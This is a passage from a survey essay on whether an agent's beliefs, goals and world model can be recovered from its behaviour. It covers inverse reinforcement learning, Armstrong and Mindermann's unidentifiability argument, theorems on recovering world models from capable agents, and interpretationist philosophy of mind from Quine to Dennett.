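Tsakas adapts an example from those letters. A man is paralysed and may or may not recover within a year. His wife will pay at most $10,000 for insurance that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of recovery, but a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can enjoy it together. Someone who assumed that money was worth the same to her either way would conclude from her choice that she thinks he has a 90 per cent chance.

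Some decision theorists reply that the discrepancy doesn't matter, because both descriptions predict the same choices and her probability is only part of a model of those choices. Tsakas instead assumes that she has an actual belief which her choices fail to reveal, and argues that other people may need to know it. For example, an employer who would keep the husband on only if his chance of recovery exceeded 80 per cent would make a bad decision by relying on the figure of 90 per cent. The two sides agree about the mathematics but disagree about whether the wife's belief is indeterminate or merely underdetermined by her choices.

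Tsakas also proposes a way to find out what she believes. Suppose her husband enters a trial in which he has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a new drug and otherwise receives a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he received, so her bets on that question should reveal her probabilities. If her bets imply a 0.2 probability that he received the placebo if he recovers and 0.6 if he doesn't, these figures average out to the known 0.5 only if her overall probability of recovery is 0.25. Her probability that he receives the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.1, her probability that he will recover without the drug.

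The method requires that she has no stake in which treatment her husband received, and Tsakas acknowledges that ordinary choices can't test this. This is more plausible than assuming that she values money equally whether or not he recovers. But it is still an assumption about her desires, and the observer needs it before learning anything about her beliefs.

### Inferring a reward function from a policy

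AI agents usually make a long series of choices, each affecting the situation they face next. Researchers represent an agent's goal by a reward function, which gives a number to each state of the environment, or to each action in each state. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, usually giving less weight to later rewards. Reinforcement learning is used to find a good policy for a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the reverse problem, finding which reward functions would explain a given optimal policy, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000.

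Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system for Google Maps that used inverse reinforcement learning to infer travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But many reward functions explain any given policy. The simplest gives every state the same reward, which makes all actions equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

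Reward functions that differ in less trivial ways can also produce the same choices. Suppose a delivery robot can travel from a depot to a customer through either a park or a market, and cannot stop on the way. It gets 0 for entering the park and 3 for going on to the customer, or 1 for entering the market and 1 for going on. The park route is worth 3 in total and the market route 2, so the robot goes through the park. Now add 5 to the reward for entering the park and subtract 5 from the reward for leaving it. The park route gives 5 and then −2, which still totals 3, so the robot takes the same route. But the original rewards fit a robot that wants to reach the customer, while the altered ones fit a robot that wants to be in the park and dislikes leaving.

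This change is an example of potential-based shaping. Choose any number h(s), known as a potential, for each state s. Then replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where β is the discount factor, the weight on a reward one step later, and E[h(s′)] is the average potential of the states that the action may lead to. The agent gains each state's potential on entering it and gives it back on leaving. Over a whole journey, its expected total changes only by an amount that depends on where it started, so the best policy remains the best.

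*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) emphasises that no amount of data from a single environment removes this ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that rewards can also differ arbitrarily in situations the agent never enters.

### Watching the agent in several environments

The two delivery robots would behave differently if they could end their journeys in the park. The one that wants to reach the customer would carry on for its 3 points, while the one that likes the park would stop there and keep its 5. Researchers tested an agent's goal in a similar way in the video game CoinRun, by moving the coin away from its usual place.

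*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) examines how much an experimenter can learn about an agent's reward function by observing its behaviour in different environments. Amin and Singh assumed that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, and that the experimenter can change where each action leads within a fixed set of states. They proved that a small number of well-chosen environments is enough to recover the reward function, except for the choice of zero and unit. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard these as the same incentives in different units, like dollars and cents. Rawat and Rust report a later result that two environments can be enough if the effects of actions differ enough between them.

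No such experiment can rule out a constant reward function, because an agent that values all states equally could do anything, including exactly what an agent with a real goal would do. Amin and Singh deal with this by requiring their method to succeed only for agents whose rewards are not constant, a sensible restriction that no experiment could justify.

The fixed set of states is also an assumption. As in the mouse and cheese experiment, the method can find rewards only for the states that the experimenter chose to list.

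*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what expert demonstrations and comparisons between pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, leave undetermined about the reward function. It also examines when the remaining ambiguity matters. Shaping does no harm if the reward function is only used to train another agent in the same environment, but it can produce the wrong behaviour in a new one.

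*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) compares three common assumptions about how an agent's behaviour depends on its rewards. The simplest is that the agent is optimal, in which case its choices show which action it ranks highest but not by how much. The other two allow for randomness, which can reveal more. In a standard model that Rawat and Rust describe, the difference in value between two actions is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. With the usual choice of units, an agent that picks one action 73 per cent of the time and the other 27 per cent values the first about 1 unit more than the second. If its choices vary for another reason, such as deliberate exploration, the frequencies don't measure this difference in value.

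Skalse and Abate note that the standard models describe people poorly. For example, in most of them people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but psychologists have found that the rate falls as rewards become more distant.

### When the agent may be irrational

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) asked what an observer can infer about an agent without assuming how rational it is. They divided the agent into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns reward functions into policies. A rational planner produces the best policy for any reward function it receives, and a biased planner produces a worse one. The observer knows the agent's entire policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

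A man who eats a slice of cake every evening may want cake and be good at getting what he wants. He may instead want to avoid cake but be so irrational that he always does the opposite of what he wants. Or he may want nothing and have a decision process that makes him eat cake regardless of his goals.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for no cake | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Eats cake |
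| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Eats cake |
| Ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | Eats cake |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar pairs exist for any policy, however complicated. A planner that picks the highest immediate reward will reproduce the policy if whatever the policy does in each situation earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. If a rational planner produces a policy from the reward function R, an anti-rational planner produces the same policy from −R. A planner that just outputs the policy needs no rewards.

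Observing the agent in more environments doesn't narrow down its goal, because the policy already covers every situation the agent could face, and each pair of planner and reward produces the whole policy. Amin and Singh's experiments worked only under the assumption that the agent was optimal, which excludes the anti-rational planner.

An assistant that wanted to help the man might bring him cake or hide it, depending on which of these pairs it accepted. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the assistant adopts, the man might have a reward function for which that policy falls short of the best one by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

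### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits their data, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. To illustrate their argument, suppose the shortest program for the man's whole policy is 1,000,000 bits long.

1. Running a planner on its reward function produces the policy, and the instruction to do so takes only a few bits. So no pair that fits the man can be much shorter than 1,000,000 bits, or it would provide a shorter program for his policy.
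2. A planner that ignores rewards and outputs his policy needs little more than the policy itself. Together with an empty reward function, it might take 1,000,100 bits, which is close to the minimum.
3. A pair that matches our own judgement of the man must also specify which of his actions are mistakes, and how serious they are. His policy doesn't contain this information, so the pair is probably longer.
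4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds only a few bits. So even if our preferred pair were among the shortest, a preference for simplicity could not distinguish it from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove all of this except the third step, which they call a conjecture. To support it, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the buyers' irrationality would need to include such details. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

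The proofs depend on the programming language. A contrived language could use the single symbol "0" to stand for the correct pair, which would make that pair the shortest to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, have short programs. Choosing a language to favour the correct pair would also require already knowing which pair was correct.

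A stronger objection to the conjecture is that brains are small compared with the number of situations they can deal with, so the shortest program for a person's policy might itself work by running a realistic planner on a realistic reward function. But this would only produce a tie, because the realistic pair would be about as short as both the pair with an empty reward function and the reversed pair.

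Physics has a similar ambiguity, but it matters less there. Physicists divide the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. They could instead propose a "law" that generates the entire history from no initial conditions, at little extra length. One could object that the argument about goals would therefore also make the laws of physics unknowable, which nobody concludes. But the alternative law makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so choosing between them has little practical effect, whereas rival accounts of a person's goals imply opposite ways of helping that person.

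Other measures of simplicity do not solve the problem either. If the measure also counts running time, the planner that ignores rewards still scores as simple, because it runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude that planner. But a combination of two unwanted pairs, with one used in some situations and the other in the rest, could still meet this requirement.

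Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply them. They think people already rely on such assumptions, since people often agree about what a friend wants and when the friend is being foolish. Even the weak assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude the anti-rational planner, though it would leave many other pairs of planner and goals. Evolution can't easily justify this assumption, because natural selection acts on what animals do, and an animal with both its planner and its goals reversed would do the same things.

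### Inferring the goal and the world model together

The experiments with several environments assume that the observer knows what the agent expects its actions to do. These expectations are part of the agent's world model, the assumptions about its environment that its choices depend on. An observer of an AI system often has to infer the world model as well as the goal.

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns when the rewards, the world model and the discount factor must all be inferred from a policy. For an environment with three states and two actions, their formula gives 22 unknown numbers, but the policy supplies only three.

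One of their examples shows how little a policy may reveal about a world model. In the standard model of noisy choice, an observer can fit any behaviour by making the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. All states then have the same value to the agent, so it doesn't matter where the agent thinks its actions lead. The delivery robot might believe that the park leads to the customer, back to the depot or anywhere else, and this reward would fit its behaviour equally well.

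Economists get definite answers by fixing some of the unknowns in advance. Many assume rational expectations, meaning that people's probabilities match the true ones. They can then estimate those probabilities from data about the environment and have only the rewards left to infer, but they can never discover with this method that someone has a false belief. Others assume the rewards instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want only to win the game, and then inferred how they thought the direction of a serve would affect their chances.

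According to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), which summarises the mathematics as of September 2026, observers who know the goal of a sufficiently capable agent can recover much of its world model from its behaviour. If they don't know the goal, they can't recover both the goal and the world model without further assumptions, even in principle. Rawat and Rust report that certain changes to an environment would have the same effect on behaviour under every reward function that fits the observations, so observers can still safely predict the effects of those changes.

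### From what observers can infer to what is true

All these theorems show that an observer who knew an agent's entire policy still couldn't deduce what the agent believes and wants. Concluding that there is no fact about this requires the further premise that only the agent's policy could make claims about its beliefs and desires true. Logical behaviourists accept this premise. Someone who thinks that an agent's internal states, surroundings or history also matter can accept every theorem and still hold that the woman with the umbrella thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, not 0.25.

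The premise is easy to accept when two reward functions differ only in their units, since nobody thinks a robot's goal is really in dollars rather than cents. It is much harder to accept for the man who eats cake, because there seems to be a real question about whether he wants the cake or wants to avoid it, even if his policy fits both answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a case in which something other than behaviour seems to show what a person wants. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing confidently. Alice can fold, which gives Bob the money, or call, which gives it to whoever has the better hand. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because her hand is so strong. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and expect to lose because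 he has been so confident.

Now suppose we can read the program that makes Alice's choice. One program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. Another might estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. The first appears to want money and the second appears to want Bob to win, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we can draw these conclusions only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. A programmer could rename "chance of winning" as "chance of losing" without changing what the program does, so something other than the name has to determine what the variable represents.

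## How much of a system's world model can be recovered from its behaviour

An observer who already knows an agent's goal can learn much more about its world model from its choices than one who has to infer the goal too. Since 2024, researchers have proved that when the goal is known and the tests are varied enough, a capable agent's choices reveal a detailed world model, including numerical probabilities.

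### Agents that cope with changes to their environment

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that keep making good decisions after someone alters their environment. It represents the environment as a causal network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each effect given its causes. An intervention, such as producing smoke with a smoke machine, changes a variable from outside. Levine notes that this need not make fire more likely, although seeing smoke does.

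Levine explains the main idea of the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose an AI system treats infections in a simulated clinic. One drug cures only bacterial infections, the other only viral ones, and the AI scores 1 for each cure. An observer wants to know what share of patients the AI expects to have bacterial infections.

The observer tells the AI that a fraction q of the patients, chosen at random, now have a bacterial infection regardless of what they had before. The observer raises q gradually from 0. If the AI thinks the share of patients with a bacterial infection was originally p, it will think the new share is q + (1 − q)p, and it should switch to the bacterial drug when this reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

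This calculation depends on knowing the AI's utilities. If curing a bacterial infection had a utility of 1.5 for the AI, it would switch when the new share reached 0.4, and the same switch at q = 0.375 would imply that p = 0.04. As with the neighbours and their umbrellas, different combinations of probabilities and utilities can produce the same behaviour.

Richens and Everitt repeat this procedure with many mixtures of interventions to recover the whole network of variables that affect the agent's score, including those the agent can't observe. They recover it exactly if the agent always chooses optimally. If the agent's expected score is at most δ below the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the procedure may miss weak causal links.

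These results need strong assumptions. The agent must do well after interventions on any variable, and after any random mixture of such interventions. It knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new conditions. Richens and Everitt compare its situation to that of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment and must make good decisions there without experimenting. Their proof also covers only decisions that don't change the environment the score depends on, so it applies to a system that labels images but not to a robot that moves things around. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, which addresses this restriction.

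There are also rare exceptions where a variable doesn't affect the agent's expected score. For instance, it might make an outcome more erratic without changing its average. An agent that maximises its expected score would ignore this effect, so its choices couldn't reveal it.

### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goal instead. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action in each state has fixed probabilities of leading to other states, called transition probabilities. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.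 For every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose an observer wants to find the probability that a robot's push will open a stiff door. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can flash a red light and then have the door open at most r times in ten pushes, or flash a green light and then have the door open more than r times in ten pushes. The door closes after each push. If each push independently has a 0.3 probability of opening the door, a robot that wants to succeed will flash green when r is 2 or less and red when r is 3 or more.

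| r | Chance of at most r openings | Chance of more than r openings | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Green |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Green |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Red |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The robot switches to red at r = 3, so the observer estimates the probability at about 3 in 10. The observer needs to see only the light, not the pushes. Richens and colleagues prove that applying this method to every transition recovers the environment's transition probabilities from the policy. If P is a true probability and P̂ is the estimate, then

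|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most 0.07 with goals of depth 101 and 0.035 with goals of depth 401. Halving the error therefore takes goals about four times as deep. With goals of depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.07 even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent.

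The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If P is 0.001 and the goals have a depth of 101, the permitted error is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent may not know that the event can happen. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent's goals concern only the next step, even an optimal policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is.

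They also tested a version of the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error was still low and fell at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is less than one half. If δ is one half or more, an agent could choose between the red and green lights by tossing a coin, whatever the value of r, and its choices would reveal nothing about the door. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) showed that the agent need only do well on average over a suitable set of goals.

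### The true world and the agent's picture of it

The robot's choices reveal how often the door really opens because the theorem assumes that the robot is good at achieving goals in the real environment. This assumption largely rules out false beliefs. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they aim to prove that an agent has learned the true transition probabilities, not to recover the subjective world model it uses to choose actions.

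The same procedure recovers the agent's subjective world model if the observer assumes instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to that model, whether or not the model is true. For example, a robot that wrongly thinks the door opens six times in ten would switch lights at r = 6. But the observer is then assuming that the robot has a world model and acts on it, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

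Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem shows only that a policy contains the information in a world model, not that the agent plans with it. Logical behaviourists would see little difference between the two, but someone who thinks beliefs are internal states that cause behaviour would want further evidence.

Even perfect success at every goal leaves some causal questions open. Suppose fire and smoke always appear in the same time step. The transition probabilities are compatible with either causing the other, and Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is right. It would need to know only if someone intervened on one of them, as in the tests that Richens and Everitt used.

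### When the observer has seen only one environment

Observers often want to use records of an AI system's behaviour in one environment to predict what it will do in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how far such records narrow down the system's world model. It represents the world model as a structural causal model, in which each observed variable is an exact function of other observed variables and hidden factors. The hidden factors have probabilities, and no variable can cause itself, even indirectly. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a fixed value. The paper treats the probabilities implied by the model as the system's beliefs, without claiming that the model resembles anything inside the system.

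The paper assumes that the AI is "grounded", meaning its model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of each decision in the original environment. It also assumes that the AI chooses whatever it expects to give the highest utility, and that the observer has a record of that utility. The AI is weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, whichever compatible world model the AI has. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

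The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. The outcome is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise, and blood pressure is also either 0 or 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at 1. The table compares two world models, A and B. Each pair of numbers gives the outcome with treatment 0, then with treatment 1.

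| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcomes, both models | Pressure fixed at 1, model A | Pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The two models agree about all patients who don't take the second drug, so no amount of data from the original environment could show which one the AI has. With model A, it will give the new patients treatment 1, because it expects treatment 1 to score 0.8 and treatment 0 to score 0.2. With model B, it will give them treatment 0, because it expects treatment 0 to score 0.8 and treatment 1 to score 0.4.

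Types 1 and 4 already have a blood pressure of 1, so the second drug doesn't change their outcomes. They contribute 0.2 to the average score of treatment 0 and 0.4 to that of treatment 1. The other three types make up 60 per cent of patients, and nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment when their blood pressure is 1. In the worst case for treatment 1, they all do well with treatment 0 and badly with treatment 1. Treatment 0 then averages 0.8 and treatment 1 averages 0.4, so treatment 1 is worse by 0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, the responses are reversed and the averages are 0.2 and 1, so treatment 0 is worse by 0.8.

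Treatment 1's advantage over treatment 0 could therefore be as low as −0.4, and treatment 0's advantage over treatment 1 could be as low as −0.8. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other's lowest possible advantage is above zero. Neither figure is, so the AI isn't even weakly predictable. The data still narrow the range of possible advantages, since both figures would be −1 without them.

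The paper's first theorem generalises this comparison of worst and best cases. Suppose the new situation sets some variables Z to the values z, and the AI observes the context c before choosing. In the records of decision d, let m(d) be the share of all cases that have both the context c and the values z, and let a(d) be the average utility in those cases. Let u(d) be the share of all cases in which Z had some other value, so that the data don't show what would happen if it were z. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. The lowest and highest utilities that the AI could expect from d in the new situation are then

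lowest(d) = a(d)m(d) / (m(d) + u(d)),

highest(d) = (a(d)m(d) + u(d)) / (m(d) + u(d)).

The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if lowest(d) − highest(d*) is above zero for some other decision d.

The medical AI observes no context, so both denominators equal 1. When d is treatment 1 and d* is treatment 0, the difference is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. Swapping the treatments gives 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. No outcomes among these patients could have ruled out either treatment, because only 40 per cent of them have a blood pressure of 1. Even if treatment 1 had always worked for that group and treatment 0 never had, the difference would be 0.4 − (0 + 0.6) = −0.2.

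Weaker assumptions make the AI less predictable. If its probabilities may differ slightly from the true ones, the two bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88 in the paper's calculation. If its real goal only approximates the recorded outcome, matching it in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the patient does well, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the relation between the goal and the outcome is completely unknown, both bounds are −1 and the data are useless. The data are also useless if the AI learns that the causes of blood pressure have changed but not how. But records from several environments can narrow the range.

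The records don't determine the AI's belief, because models A and B differ in a way that hasn't been tested. If the observer tells the AI about the second drug and it chooses treatment 1, that would rule out model B. Many other models would remain, because a single choice shows which treatment the AI prefers but not by how much. In Richens and Everitt's procedure, the observer would go on to test mixtures of interventions until finding the points at which the AI switches treatments. Their positive result is consistent with this negative one because their observer has far more evidence.

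Even then, an agent's behaviour doesn't settle all of its beliefs. Suppose two drugs each cure half of all patients. An agent may know this without knowing whether both drugs cure the same patients or each cures only those the other fails. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of the transition probabilities doesn't in general settle what would have happened to the same patient on the other drug. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* reaches a similar conclusion about whether an AI thinks a decision is fair, meaning that the outcome would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Whatever the AI does in the original environment, its behaviour is compatible with it believing that the decision is perfectly fair.

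### Agents that are competent only in places

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent is good at every long goal. They prove that if an agent isn't optimal and bases its actions only on the current state and its goal, then however small a fraction of the best possible success rate one picks, the agent will fall below it on some long enough goal. Small failures can add up, so that an agent 99 per cent as likely as the best agent to complete one step is less than 1 per cent as likely to complete 500 such steps in a row.

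They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent does well on these goals, they certify the transition and estimate its probability from the agent's choices. In one test with goals of depth 100, their method guaranteed an error below 0.67 percentage points, while the earlier formula allowed errors of up to 5.31. However, the tester needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether to certify the transition.

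When the agent does badly, its behaviour may fit a false world model better than the true one. Suppose the stiff door opens three times in ten, but the robot flashes the green light at r = 5, betting that the door will open more than five times. The robot may know the true probability and have chosen badly, or it may have chosen well given a false belief that the door opens six times in ten. Lu and colleagues prove in general that if an agent does badly on a set of goals in the real environment, there is a false world model on which the same policy does well. The observer has to decide whether the agent is irrational or has a false belief, much as with the man who eats cake.

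Lu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent in a maze of 625 cells. They placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and some paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent took nearly optimal routes to the key and the door, but often went in loops when its goal was to write on the paper. They say they can't tell from poor performance alone whether an agent has planned badly or has an inaccurate world model.

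In this experiment, however, the agent planned its routes with a stored set of transition probabilities, which Lu and colleagues had estimated from its random walks. It therefore had a definite world model, even though its behaviour near the pen was not enough to determine what that model contained.

### The observer names the variables

All of these methods, like those for inferring goals, start with a list of states or variables that the observer has already named. The robot's observer chooses the state "door open", and the procedure supplies the number 0.3. Levine asks whose variables a recovered world model should use, since an AI might divide up the world differently from people.

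Cifuentes shows that the recovery theorem still holds if the agent receives the same input in every state, so that it can never see the results of its actions. It holds because the goals refer to the underlying states. The robot must still bet correctly on how often the door will open, even if it never sees the door. Cifuentes points out that such an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, the agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

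Suppose a robot waters plants in a greenhouse with a liquid, A. Another liquid, B, has the same effects on plants, and no difference between them ever affects the robot's inputs. An observer defines a state called "A in the can" and uses either-or goals to find that the robot's policy implies a 0.9 probability that pouring A revives a drooping plant. In a second greenhouse, an identical robot waters plants with B. Another observer defines a state called "B in the can", runs the same tests, gets the same answers and concludes that pouring B revives a drooping plant with probability 0.9.

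The two conclusions are about different liquids only because the observers named different liquids at the start. The same would happen with any environment and a duplicate with the same inputs and transition probabilities, such as Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth. A policy that succeeds in one will succeed in the other, and the procedure will return the same numbers for both.

One might reply that the observer should put both liquids in one greenhouse and refer to them separately in the robot's goals. Suppose a tap produces A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent, and the robot can't tell which has come out. The observer offers it either-or goals about how many of ten cans will contain A, then does the same for B. If the robot switches at r = 7 for A and r = 3 for B, its policy treats the two liquids differently, and the robot may seem to have a belief about A in particular.

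But the robot distinguishes the liquids only by the words in its instructions. Suppose someone swaps the liquids, so that the tap produces B 70 per cent of the time, and the observer starts counting a goal that contains the word "A" as achieved when the cans contain the right number of Bs. The robot receives the same instructions, makes the same choices and succeeds just as often. The observer's scoring, which isn't part of the robot's behaviour, links the word "A" to one liquid rather than the other.

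The tests Richens and Everitt used have the same limit. If the robot's score depends only on the plants' health, swapping A for B never changes the best decision, so the robot's choices can't reveal a belief about which liquid it has. If the score counts only plants that received A, the swap could change the best decision. But the robot can respond only if someone tells it about the swap, and the observer again has to say which liquid the message refers to.

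A defender of these methods could reply that every measurement requires someone to decide what to measure. This is fair if the aim is to predict what the robot will do, because it will pour either liquid in the same way. The theorems also limit rival interpretations, because a substitute for A must have the same probabilities of leading to every other state that the tests cover. Far fewer things could replace A than could replace heat for Dennett's thermostat. Still, the observer recovers only a pattern of relations, like the thermostat's "belief" that the A is too F. If the robot does have a belief about liquid A rather than B, something besides its policy must make that true.

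Levine describes early work on when two models that make the same predictions must have variables that can be translated from one model to the other. Such translations could help people understand an AI whose concepts differ from theirs. But they can't show whether a robot's belief is about liquid A or liquid B, because a model of one liquid translates perfectly into a model of the other.

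## Choosing the best interpretation of the behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann treated assumptions about people's goals and rationality as tools that an observer needs. Interpretationists give such assumptions a larger role because they think a system has a belief or goal if attributing it belongs to the best overall interpretation of the system's behaviour. On this view, the standards for a good interpretation help make it true that the system believes one thing rather than another.

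Robert Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, explains the idea with an imaginary man called Karl. Everyone can agree that Karl has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the correct interpretation of Karl ascribes them to him. Most people would say the interpretation is correct because it matches what Karl believes and wants. Interpretationists reverse the explanation and say that Karl believes and wants these things because the correct interpretation ascribes them to him. To avoid a circle, they have to say what makes an interpretation correct without mentioning what Karl believes. Their answer also has to single out one interpretation, or at least a group of very similar ones.

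### Translating a stranger

Quine gave the problem its best-known form in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist visits people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a local says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also rabbit parts attached to one another, and "Gavagai" could refer to those. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could point at the ears, then at the feet, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. But that requires translating the local word for "same", and if the linguist translates it as "part of the same animal as", a "yes" fits rabbit parts too. Quine concluded that several complete translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no fact makes one of them right.

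Donald Davidson, who built on Quine's work, added a principle of charity. Interpreters should assume that speakers are mostly consistent and mostly right about what is around them. Charity excludes "elephant" as a translation of "Gavagai", because the speaker would be wrong every time, but it doesn't exclude "attached rabbit parts", which makes the speaker right exactly as often as "rabbit" does. Pautz (2021) points out that Davidson's method also can't ascribe beliefs to an ancestor of ours who had no language, because it starts from the sentences that an agent is disposed to hold true.

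David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), applies charity to the whole person, not just to speech. An interpreter should look for beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who had lived that person's life, which allows for reasonable mistakes. Dennett similarly proposes that an observer should assume that a system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience, and that it has the desires it ought to have. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe that there is a snake on a barstool because he rightly believes that he seems to see one and that the stool is less than a yard away.

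### Predictive success and the lectern

Dennett holds that the best interpretation is the one that predicts the most. Taking the "intentional stance" towards something means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He counts anything as a believer if this method predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

An obvious objection is that the method works on everything. Dennett illustrates this with the lectern in the room where he is speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does. Dennett replies that this interpretation has no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and the speaker chose its belief and desire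 to fit. The method does help predict a chess player's moves. Of the many legal moves in a typical position, perhaps half a dozen are reasonable, and an observer who assumes the player wants to win can ignore the rest.

This reply seems to make belief depend on the observer's ignorance. A brilliant physicist could predict the chess player from the motion of particles, and would no more need the intentional stance for the player than we need it for the lectern. Dennett answers with an example in which Mrs Gardner tells her husband over the phone to pick up a bottle of wine on his way home with his boss. A human listener predicts that within an hour a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian physicist can predict the same, but only by calculating every turn, near-collision and stop on the way. If the Martian doesn't know about beliefs and desires, the human's success will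 look like magic. So although observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, its success depends on a real pattern in the husband's behaviour, which is there even for an observer who can predict without it.

Predictive success is a good reason to count the husband as a believer and the lectern as an object, but it is less useful for deciding exactly what he believes. If two interpretations both predict that the wine will arrive, its arrival supports them equally.

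### The bubble puzzle

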